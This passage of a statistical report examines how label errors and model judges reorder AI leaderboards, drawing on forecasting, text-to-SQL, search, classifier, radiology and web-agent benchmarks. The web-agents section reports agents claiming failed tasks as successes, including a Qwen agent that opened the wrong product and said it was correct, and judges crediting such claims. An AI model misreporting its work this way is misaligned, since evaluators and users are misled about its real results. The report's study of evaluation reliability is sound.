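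The limit of 2e also holds for these questions, but it is of little use when a key has many errors. In the BIRD benchmark, models turn plain questions into database queries. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37% of the reference answers in BIRD's development set of 1,534 tasks are wrong, which would put the limit at 74 percentage points.

They therefore estimated how much the errors might cancel out. They assumed that every wrong answer moves the gap between two systems by the maximum of 2/N, where N is the number of tasks, but that the errors are independent and each may favour either system. With 564 wrong answers, the standard deviation of the total movement is 2√564/1,534, or 3.1 points. A lead must then be at least 5.09 points to be reliable at 95% confidence. By this standard, the first-placed system on the development set is indistinguishable from the next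 20.

Zhou and colleagues call their analysis conservative because similar systems tend to gain or lose together when someone corrects an answer. The analysis overstates how far each error moves the gap, but it also assumes that errors don't systematically favour either system. If 55% of the errors favoured one system and 45% the other, each by the maximum amount, the gap would move by more than 7 points. A lead above 5.09 points is therefore safe from independent errors, but not necessarily from shared mistakes.

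### Two forecasting leaderboards

The gaps on FutureSearch's leaderboards are much smaller than the limit of 2e. On BTF-2, neighbouring agents are 0.011 to 0.013 Brier points apart. On its successor, BTF-3, which has 2,386 questions, they are at most 0.011 apart, and two agents are tied. If 4.9% of the labels were flipped, the limit would be 0.098, about twice the distance between first and last place on BTF-2. In the worst case, wrong labels could then reverse the order of any two agents on either leaderboard.

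The likelihood of a reversal depends on how much more the leader shares the resolver's mistakes than its rival does. If the leader gave the wrong recorded answers, on average, δ more probability than its rival did, its measured lead is too large by 2eδ, where e is the error rate. The rival is actually ahead if δ is greater than the measured gap divided by 2e. The table gives this break-even value of δ for two error rates. The first is the 2% of answers that the expert found to be flipped in the original FutureSearch sample, and the second treats the whole 4.9% as flipped.

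| Neighbouring agents | Measured gap | Break-even δ if 2% are flipped | Break-even δ if 4.9% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BTF-2** | | | |
| FutureSearch Agent and Opus 4.6 | 0.011 | 28 points | 11 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.011 | 28 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.011 | 28 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 | 0.013 | 33 points | 13 points |
| **BTF-3** | | | |
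| FutureSearch SOTA and Claude Opus 5 | 0.005 | 13 points | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.011 | 28 points | 11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra | 0.003 | 8 points | 3 points |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.002 | 5 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.004 | 10 points | 4 points |
| Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.001 | 3 points | 1 point |
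| Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.007 | 18 points | 7 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.3 | 0.000 | 0 points | 0 points |

The BTF-2 order looks fairly safe if 2% or fewer of its labels are flipped, which is plausible because FutureSearch removed its riskiest questions. At 2%, the order would reverse only if the two agents' forecasts on the mislabeled questions differed by an average of 28 points, all in the same direction, which would be a large gap between two strong agents. At 4.9%, an average difference of 11 points would be enough, which seems more plausible.

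Gemini 3 Pro supplied most of the BTF-2 labels, so shared mistakes would probably favour Gemini 3.1 Pro over agents from other companies. If so, Opus 4.6's true lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is larger than measured, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's true lead over GPT-5.4 is smaller. Liptay and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same notes and prompt as Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer model scored better, at 0.129 against 0.138. Because Gemini 3 Pro had supplied most of the labels, wrong ones were more likely to hide part of this improvement than to create it.

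Liptay and colleagues also say that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score, which describes its statistical precision. With 1% of labels flipped, an average difference of 20 percentage points between two agents' forecasts on those questions would be enough to create or cancel a gap of that size.

On BTF-3, the order from third to seventh place is the least secure. All the gaps between neighbours in that range could be luck, according to FutureSearch's own significance tests. Wrong labels also add doubt about some gaps that passed the tests, such as GPT-6 Astra's lead of 0.006 over Muse Spark 1.3. If 2% of labels were flipped, an average difference of 15 points between the two agents' forecasts on those questions would be enough to erase this lead. The leaderboard page gives no error rate for the BTF-3 answers, so the real figure may not be close to either column of the table.

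Wrong labels are less likely to reverse the top two entries on BTF-3 than their gap of 0.005 suggests. FutureSearch SOTA combines several forecasts, including one from Claude Opus 5, so the two entries probably give similar probabilities on most questions. A wrong label then raises or lowers both scores by nearly the same amount.

BTF-3 also has 371 numeric questions, each counting three times as much as a yes-or-no question in the overall score. If numeric scores run from 0 to 1, one wrong figure could in theory change the gap between two agents by up to 0.0019, compared with 0.0006 for a flipped yes-or-no answer. A small misreading would have much less effect, but a figure in the wrong units might come close to that maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its BTF-3 results from FutureSearch's site, so any such errors carry over to its results too.

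### Why resampling does not reveal wrong labels

Both leaderboards use the bootstrap to show how certain their scores are. This is the same random resampling method in which Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in every sample of the original test. Each resampled set has as many questions as the original, with some repeated and others left out, but every question keeps its recorded answer, even if it is wrong. In the example with agents A and B, B would lead in about 94% of the resampled sets, although A is the better agent. With ten times as many questions and the same pattern of errors, B would lead in nearly all of them.

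Bosse and colleagues call the ranking in their original test "highly stable" because GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of their samples. GPT-5 would therefore very probably win again on similar questions with the same resolver, but this does not mean there is a 99.1% chance that it is the better forecaster. The gap between their scores was 0.006. If 4.9% of the labels were flipped, and GPT-5 gave the wrong answers on those questions just 6 percentage points more probability than GPT-5 Mini did, correcting the labels would erase the gap.

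Confidence intervals have the same limitation. Liptay and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.012 on all 1,417 questions, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.021. Four times as many questions would make the interval about half as wide but would not reduce the bias from shared mistakes. If 2% of labels were flipped and one agent gave those wrong answers 10 percentage points more probability than the other did, the bias would be 0.004 regardless of the number of questions. With more than about 2,100 questions, this bias would exceed the standard error of the comparison.

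A separate set of questions doesn't solve the problem if the same process labels it. BIRD has a hidden test set in addition to the public set that Zhou and colleagues examined. They calculated that if the hidden set were a clean, independent test, the rankings of the top 30 systems on the two sets should have a Kendall correlation of about 0.41. The actual correlation was 0.664, and systems with nearly equal scores kept their order far more often than expected.

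Zhou and colleagues suggest that both sets contain similar errors that favour the same systems. They also accept that their model may exaggerate the uncertainty in the public ranking. If so, the high correlation could reflect real differences in skill. Shared errors and real skill would each make the two rankings agree, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

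## What happened to rankings when labels were corrected or judges replaced

Resampling leaves wrong labels in place, so a better test is to score the same agents against a second set of labels and compare the two rankings. Researchers have run this test on search engines, image classifiers, text classifiers, agents that query databases and systems that write radiology reports. In some tests the rankings barely changed, but in one the leader fell to seventh place.

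### Search engines

Researchers have long done such tests on search systems, because the labels have always been matters of opinion. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised since the early 1990s, teams submit *runs*, each listing the documents that a system found for a fixed set of queries, best first for each query. Assessors read the documents near the top of the lists and decide which are relevant. The assessors are the resolver, and their decisions form a shared key. A run scores well if it puts relevant documents near the top.

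Two careful assessors can disagree about whether a document is relevant, so Voorhees tested whether the choice of assessor changes the ranking. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports the result for runs from TREC-6, the 1997 conference. Voorhees ranked the runs with the official judgments and again with a second, independent set. The two sets agreed only moderately on individual documents (κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means that only about 5% of the pairs of runs changed order. A strict assessor tends to lower every run's score, and many of the other disagreements cancel out over many documents and queries.

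Language models can now grade relevance in place of human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors during TREC's 2024 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using passages found by a search system. The comparison covered only the search step and included 77 runs from 19 teams. GPT-4o graded passages from 0 to 3 for all 301 queries, and people graded the same passages for 27 of those queries.

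GPT-4o graded more leniently than people did. For an average query, it gave the lowest grade to 108 of about 330 passages, while people gave that grade to 172. The rankings of runs based on the two sets of grades still agreed closely, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o's judgments can replace human ones for comparing runs.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute that conclusion. They report a tau of 0.89 for all systems, almost the same as for Voorhees's two sets of judgments. But they point out that Faggioli and colleagues had already reached 0.86 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and still argued against giving up human assessors. Clarke and Dietz's own objections concern the best systems and those that use the same model as the judge.

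### The best search systems

Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for smaller groups of runs, each made up of the runs that scored best under the human judgments. They also simulated every team using the judge in its own system, by re-sorting each run's passages by GPT-4o's grades.

| Runs compared | Tau between people and GPT-4o, runs as submitted | Tau after re-sorting every run by GPT-4o's grades |
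|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top 20 runs as submitted, the human and GPT-4o rankings ordered 24% of the pairs differently. The run that GPT-4o ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the run that people ranked first was sixth in the GPT-4o ranking.

Including weak systems in a ranking can hide disagreement between judges about the top systems, because any reasonable judge can tell weak systems from strong ones. For example, if two judges rank 75 runs and disagree only on the order of 46 of the 190 pairs within the top 20, Kendall's tau is 0.52 for the top 20 but 0.97 for all 75.

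The low tau for the top 20 runs doesn't prove that GPT-4o is a worse judge than a second person would be. The best runs tend to score close together, so small differences in judgment can reorder them, and people had judged only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the differences could be statistical noise. A fair test would compare GPT-4o's figure with the tau between two groups of human assessors for the top 20 runs, but Voorhees's 0.90 covers all runs.

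A run that Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo designed to exploit an automatic judge gives clearer evidence of bias. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, had a model compare the best ones in pairs, and sorted the list by the results. The official GPT-4o judge ranked this run fifth, but people ranked it 28th. The team didn't need the official prompt because a similar published one worked well enough.

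Using a language model to sort results can make a search system better, so it isn't necessarily cheating. The Waterloo team also re-sorted the organisers' baseline run with a model's grades, and it rose from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking. Re-sorting also consistently improved the runs in the simulation by human standards.

But the judge, GPT-4o, then overrated the improvement. Clarke and Dietz scored runs with NDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first. After re-sorting, twelve runs scored above 0.95 with GPT-4o's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to rank the runs. The figure of −0.40 for the top five means that seven of the ten pairs changed places, but ten pairs are too few to conclude much from.

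Clarke and Dietz argue that the problem is inherent, because judging relevance and ranking by relevance are the same task. They quote Ian Soboroff of NIST, who made this point before co-authoring Upadhyay and colleagues' study. A system that used the judge to sort passages would get a perfect score. A system more accurate than the judge would lose points wherever the two disagreed, as stronger models did in Kim and colleagues' exam study.

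Clarke and Dietz say the danger is greatest when models write the queries as well as judge the results, because a model is then assessing its own assessments. FutureSearch's benchmark also uses models for both jobs, but a forecaster answers before the event, so it can't copy the resolver's answer as the Waterloo run copied the judge's. It could still learn the resolver's tendencies and adjust its probabilities to match.

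### Database agents

Rankings changed most on BIRD, a test in which agents turn ordinary-language questions into database queries. People wrote the reference queries in SQL, the standard database language, and an agent's answer is correct if its query returns the same result. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset, and found faults in 263 of them (52.8%). An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and human experts made every final decision.

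One reference query included kindergarten pupils when the question asked about grades 1 to 12. Another was meant to find what share of a certain type of trading card exists in French, but it counted each card once for every language and returned 13% instead of 48%. The 52.8% also includes ambiguous questions, so it isn't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 37% for the full development set.

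Jin and Zhu drew 100 of the 1,534 development questions at random and corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions to see how the faults affected the ranking. The average score rose from 62% to 71% after the corrections, and three agents moved nine places.

| Agent | Original questions and answers | Only the reference queries corrected, by people | Everything corrected |
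|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 69% (13th) | 71% (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 71% (7th) | 69% (11th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 75% (3rd) | 68% (13th) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 75% (3rd) | 81% (1st) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 80% (1st) | 81% (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 70% (10th) | 75% (5th) |

The Spearman correlation between the first and last of these rankings, over all 16 agents, was 0.32.

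With only 100 questions, each one is worth a percentage point, so a few answers can change an agent's rank. Fourteen of the 16 agents originally scored between 56% and 67%, where the standard error of a score is about 5 points. The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 agents. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Sampling luck is still a poor explanation for how much the ranking changed. The rankings before and after correction use the same 100 questions, so an easy or hard sample affects both. Jin and Zhu also compared the agents' original ranking on these questions with their leaderboard ranking on all 1,534. The correlation was 0.85, even though Jin and Zhu had run some of the agents on different models from the ones their makers had used. So taking a small sample and changing some of the models disturbed the order much less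 than correcting the faults did.

But Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 of the questions and corrected the background notes for 17, so some agents may have risen because they could make better use of clear instructions. In the version where people corrected only the reference queries, the published scores give a ranking that has a Spearman correlation of about 0.39 with the original one. Correcting the labels alone was therefore enough to reorder the agents.

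Jin and Zhu also tested a version in which their AI agent, instead of people, supplied the corrected queries. The resulting ranking was similar to the one from the human corrections (correlation about 0.90), with CHESS first in both. The two sets of corrections weren't independent, though, because the people had worked from the AI agent's reports.

The corrections helped agents whose answers were already right. CHESS's result changed from wrong to right on 12 questions where only the reference query changed, and on 11 of these its original query already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the human annotators had forgotten to tell the database to count each item only once. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for this task, had made the same mistake on two of those five and lost credit for them after the correction.

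Fine-tuning may have taught some models the annotators' mistakes. When people corrected only the reference queries, the four agents with a fine-tuned query-writing model gained 3.5 points on average, and the other twelve gained 9.5. Exceptions include OmniSQL, which gained 11 points despite being fine-tuned, and Contextual-SQL, which lost 4 although its query-writing model is not fine-tuned. But Contextual-SQL uses a separate scoring model to choose among several candidate queries, and its makers appear to have trained that model on BIRD, judging by the model's name.

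A corrected answer key can contain new errors. The team behind Spider 2.0-Snow, a similar benchmark, revised the questions in 71 of its 121 public examples. Jin and Zhu found that the revisions introduced new faults into six examples and lowered the share of faulty examples only from 66.1% to 62.8%.

### Text classifiers

Models trained on human labels also did worse relative to other models when Nahum, Calderon and colleagues corrected labels in four text datasets in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). The task is to decide whether a text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source. The researchers took 160 examples from each dataset and had four language models label them with several prompts. When the models' combined answer differed from the recorded label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong,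 depending on the dataset.

They then ranked nine models by how reliably each rated consistent texts above inconsistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score and rank with the original labels | Score and rank with the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model (fine-tuned) | 0.93 (1st) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| DeBERTa-v3 (fine-tuned) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.80 (8th) |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 (3rd) | 0.93 (1st) |
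| GPT-4o | 0.81 (4th) | 0.91 (4th) |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.81 (5th) | 0.91 (5th) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 (6th) | 0.91 (3rd) |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 (7th) | 0.86 (6th) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.75 (8th) | 0.85 (7th) |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.73 (9th) | 0.82 (9th) |

Most of the reordering came from one model, DeBERTa-v3, which was in six of the nine pairs that changed order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.50, and it would be 0.79 without DeBERTa-v3. The other three pairs include models whose scores were nearly tied.

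The two models that fell had been trained on other examples from the same four datasets, so they had probably learned some of the annotators' habits. The other seven had no such training, and each gained between 0.09 and 0.12.

The method of correction exaggerates this contrast, however. The experts reviewed only examples where the combined answer of four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) differed from the label. There are only two possible labels, so every correction adopted the models' combined answer. The same four models were also in the ranking, and any wrong label that matched their combined answer stayed in the key and kept counting in their favour. GPT-4o and GPT-4-mini gained about as much without being used in the correction, but they come from the same company as GPT-4.

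Before they discussed their differences, the two experts agreed on only 76% of the examples they reviewed, so their judgments were also somewhat uncertain. A fairer test would also have them review a random sample of the examples where the models accepted the label.

### Image classifiers

Correcting or removing mislabeled photographs barely changed the order of classifiers in an early test. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had crowd workers check flagged examples, with five workers per example. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. For the ranking test, they compared the order of 34 ImageNet classifiers before and after correcting the wrong labels, or removing images for which the workers couldn't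 agree on a single new label.

Correcting the labels drastically changed the ranking on the mislabelled images, the 1,428 out of 50,000 for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the patterns in annotators' mistakes as well as those in the images.

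Part of this reversal probably comes from how the images were chosen. The software had proposed each new label using ResNet-50's predictions, which gave similar networks an advantage. The same reversal appeared among 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a test with small images, but that result is based on only 18 images.

The overall ranking did not change because only 2.9% of the test images were relabelled. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if they gradually removed correctly labelled images, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test. Larger networks would generally still score higher on the original labels, so someone choosing a classifier from the published scores would pick the wrong one.

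ImageNet-Hard is a tougher case because about a third of the images it takes from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo ranked 103 classifiers on these images with the original labels, and again with labels from people who had marked every object they noticed. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

The best model's accuracy barely changed either, rising from 64.3% to 65.3%, but only because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26% of the answers the old labels marked wrong and lost it for 13% of those they marked right. When Guo counted both the old and new labels as correct, the model's accuracy rose by 8 points. Adding correct answers to a key without removing wrong ones therefore overstates the gain in accuracy.

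Guo also tested 598 images from the whole benchmark, with labels corrected by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Tau was 0.90, and the best model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points. The two correcting models missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in part of the benchmark, so correcting every wrong label might have changed the order more.

Correcting the labels changed a comparison between two kinds of classifier more than it changed the ranking. Guo looked at 22 models that had learned from images paired with text instead of from ImageNet's labels, and compared their accuracy on the hard images with what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. They scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. Some of those corrections came from the two models, whose list of possible answers came partly from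 an image-text model. On the half of the images that people had relabelled, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4. The original labels had apparently put these models at a disadvantage against classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels.

### Radiology reports

In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven systems that write chest X-ray reports correctly describe changes since the patient's previous X-ray. To make the answer key, the model Qwen2.5-32B marks each finding in the radiologist's report as improved, worsened or unchanged. It then marks the findings in each system's report in the same way. The researchers compared two model-made keys with each other and one of them with human annotations.

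Google's Gemini 3 Flash replaced Qwen in making the answer key for 400 patients' reports. Across seven measures of quality, tau between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.905 to 1. Seven systems form 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.905 means that one pair changed places. The order was identical on the main score for tracking changes in disease. Qwen still read the systems' own reports, so the experiment replaced only half of the judging.

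Clinical experts then annotated reports for 100 patients, including both the radiologists' and the systems' versions. Tau between the human and Qwen rankings was lower, ranging from 0.68 to 1, and was 0.81 on the main score. On that score, Maira2 ranked first and Libra second with either judge. The rankings differed among the lower-placed systems, four of which scored within 0.6 points of each other under the human annotations. Tau was lowest for findings that had worsened, the category in which Qwen had been least accurate in an earlier check.

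The two models may agree with each other more than either agrees with people. But the human sample was a quarter of the size, and people replaced Qwen in both steps, so some extra disagreement was likely anyway. The result is a reason for forecasting benchmarks not to treat an unchanged ranking under a second model as proof that the first model's labels were right.

### Why some rankings held

All correlations are given as Kendall's tau to make the tests easier to compare. The figures for text classifiers and database agents are calculated from the published ranks and scores.

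| Test | First labels | Second labels | Tau, all systems | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, main score | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | Same first two |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | Original key | People | 0.93 | Top ten move by up to two places |
| ImageNet-Hard, sample of all images | Original key | Two models | 0.90 | – |
| Search, TREC-6 | People | Second independent set | 0.90 | – |
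| Search, TREC 2024 | People | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.51 among the top 20 |
| Radiology, main score | People | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 | Same first two |
| Text classifiers | Original key | Experts, where models had objected | 0.50 | Second place falls to eighth |
| Database agents, everything corrected | People | People, with an AI agent's help | 0.22 | First place falls to seventh, second to eleventh |

People supplied the corrections behind both the second-highest figure and the lowest, so whether people or models made the second set of labels doesn't explain the differences. The arithmetic of a correction suggests other causes.

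A correction changes the gap between two agents only if they answered the question differently. If a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 50 wrong labels, and two agents gave different answers to 16 of those 50 questions, each of the 16 corrections moves the gap by 0.2 percentage points. If each correction is equally likely to help either agent, the standard deviation of the total change is 0.8 points. The corrections will almost certainly not reverse a lead of 3 points, but they will reverse a lead of half a point about a quarter of the time. If 14 of the 16 corrections help the trailing agent, the gap moves by 2.4 points, which is enough to reverse a lead of 2 points.

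Guo's 103 classifiers range from ordinary image networks to models pretrained on billions of images, and most pairs are probably far enough apart in score that a shift of a few points would not change their order. The same is true of TREC's full set of runs, but not of its best 20. On BIRD, most of the agents had close scores from the start.

**Number of wrong labels.** Northcutt and colleagues found large, systematic errors that hardly affected the ranking because they involved fewer than 3% of the images. Jin and Zhu corrected 48% of their questions. But the error rate alone doesn't explain how much a ranking changes. About a third of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label, a far larger share than in the text datasets, yet the classifiers kept their order better than the text models did.

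Wrong labels can change a ranking when they favour some systems over others. On ImageNet-Hard, many wrong labels probably made most of the classifiers lose a point, which lowers their scores without separating them. In the text datasets, the errors helped the two fine-tuned models and hurt the other seven. On BIRD, they hurt CHESS far more than Contextual-SQL. When people corrected only the reference queries, CHESS went from 11 points behind Contextual-SQL to 11 points ahead.

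FutureSearch's estimated error rate of 4.9% is closer to ImageNet's than to BIRD's, which suggests that comparisons between strong and weak forecasters are reliable. But neighbouring agents on BTF-2 have close scores, which makes them more like the best 20 search runs than the whole field. The human errors in the database and text tests seem to have benefited models trained on human labels. With Gemini 3 Pro as the main resolver, the agents most likely to benefit are those that reason or search as it does.

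## Grading each answer separately, and error rates that differ by agent

When a model, usually called a judge, grades each answer separately, it may accept a right answer from one agent and reject the same answer from another because the second agent worded it differently or took longer to reach it. The judge's error rate can then differ between agents even on the same question.

### From the judge's marks to the true success rate

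Two numbers describe a judge that marks answers right or wrong. *Sensitivity* (s) is the share of truly right answers that it marks right, and *specificity* (t) is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share θ of its tasks. The judge's "right" marks then consist of the successes it recognises, θs, and the failures it lets through, (1 − θ)(1 − t). The share marked right is

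p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t) = θ(s + t − 1) + (1 − t)

Solving for θ gives the usual correction:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The denominator, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose marks are unrelated to the truth. Evaluators estimate s and t from a calibration sample, a set of answers that people have marked.

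*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives a case in which a small difference in the judge's sensitivity reverses a comparison between two agents. Agent A truly succeeds on 65% of tasks and agent B on 63%. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 65% | 63% |
| Marked right, if sensitivity is 0.90 for both | 60.25% | 58.55% |
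| Marked right, if sensitivity is 0.87 for A and 0.90 for B | 58.3% | 58.55% |
| The row above, corrected with 0.90 and 0.95 for both | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| The same marks, corrected with each agent's own rates | 65% | 63% |

With equal error rates, A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.7 but survives. If the judge recognises 3% fewer of A's right answers, A falls behind by a quarter of a point. More tasks would only make the wrong order look more certain. In general,

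measured gap = J × true gap + θ_A(s_A − s_B) − (1 − θ_A)(t_A − t_B)

where J is the judge's value for agent B. The first term is the true gap, shrunk. The other two come from treating the agents differently, and they don't depend on the size of the true gap, so they matter most when two agents are close.

The fourth row of the table shows a limit of the correction. If an evaluator uses the same s and t for every agent, the formula subtracts the same constant from every score and divides by the same J. As long as J is positive, this keeps the agents in the same order and only widens the gaps between them, including gaps between agents ranked in the wrong order.

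Using each agent's own error rates fixes this, but measuring them takes a lot of work. People would have to check about 900 right answers from each agent for a 3-point difference in sensitivity to reach twice its standard error. So evaluators often measure the rates once and assume they carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgments of whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The model's sensitivity was 0.871 (61 of 70 pairs) and its specificity was 0.968 (91 of 94). The calibration sample had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls its assumption that the same rates hold for such pairs plausible but untested.

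The error rates must also use the same unit as the marks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents in production with a sensitivity of about 0.2. That sensitivity was measured over patterns of problems, but the correction needed a rate per conversation turn, so the paper treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. It also notes that a report of no problems from such a judge puts no upper limit on the actual number.

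### A measured reversal on exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports error rates for individual agents. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler removed the final answer letter before the judges saw the text, and used the exam's answer key to determine which answers were correct.

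The judges' error rates on biology differed greatly between the two models. Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's right answers correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It also marked 65% of Gemma 3's wrong answers correct, so its marks for that model depended little on whether the answer was right (J = 0.09). Gemma 3's true accuracy was higher than Qwen's, 76.6% to 71.8%, but its accuracy by Mistral's marks was lower, 69.9% to 82.6%.

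The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The corrected columns use error rates measured on Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one whose answers nobody had checked by hand.

| Subject | True lead | Mistral Large's marks | Corrected | Gemma 4's marks | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
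| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

The marks put the wrong model ahead in five of the eight comparisons, although the two models were practically tied in mathematics. The correction did not restore the right order in any of them, and it made every gap larger. Two of the uncorrected gaps are almost exactly right, but Fiedler attributes this to luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large overrated both models by about the same amount.

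Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident wrong answer in biology, but left almost no information about which model was better. With Mistral Large as judge, the 95% interval for Gemma 3's lead ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by J, which was 0.09 here, so it multiplies any sampling error by about eleven.

These judges had a harder job than most answer graders. They had no reference answer and were told to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, so a right answer with thin reasoning could fail. A judge that only matches a name against a reference should make fewer mistakes. But the result shows how far apart two agents' error rates can be with the same judge and prompt. For a benchmark such as FutureSim, where a model matches free-text forecasts to outcomes, ruling out such a gap would require checking samples from each agent.

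### Web agents

Judging is also difficult when the output is a long series of actions. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs in which four agents attempted tasks on websites, such as finding and ordering a product. Six experts decided whether each run had succeeded. On a subset that a second expert also labelled, the two agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared twelve model judges with the experts. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the runs it passed had failed.

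On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, the success rates were as follows.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's own software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent, but it overrated Qwen by 19 percentage points and GPT-4o by only 8, which reversed their order. The percentages imply that each of these two agents attempted 78 tasks, so the judge put Qwen ahead by only two tasks, and the reversal could easily not have happened. The difference in leniency is harder to attribute to chance. The judge passed 41 of Qwen's runs when only 26 had succeeded, so it must have passed at least 15 of the 52 failures, which means its specificity for Qwen was at most 71%.

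Some of the judge's mistakes came from accepting what an agent wrote about its own work. One task was to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge passed it. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge recorded a purchase. Such a judge will give more credit to an agent that describes its failures as successes than to one that admits them.

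Software checks avoid this problem but can reject correct answers. WebArena's check expected the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer. Across the benchmarks, such checks marked only 56% of successful runs as successful. On WebArena they lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points and Qwen's by 4, so they also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. Both automatic methods put these agents in the same order, which differed from the experts' order.

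### When the error depends on the run

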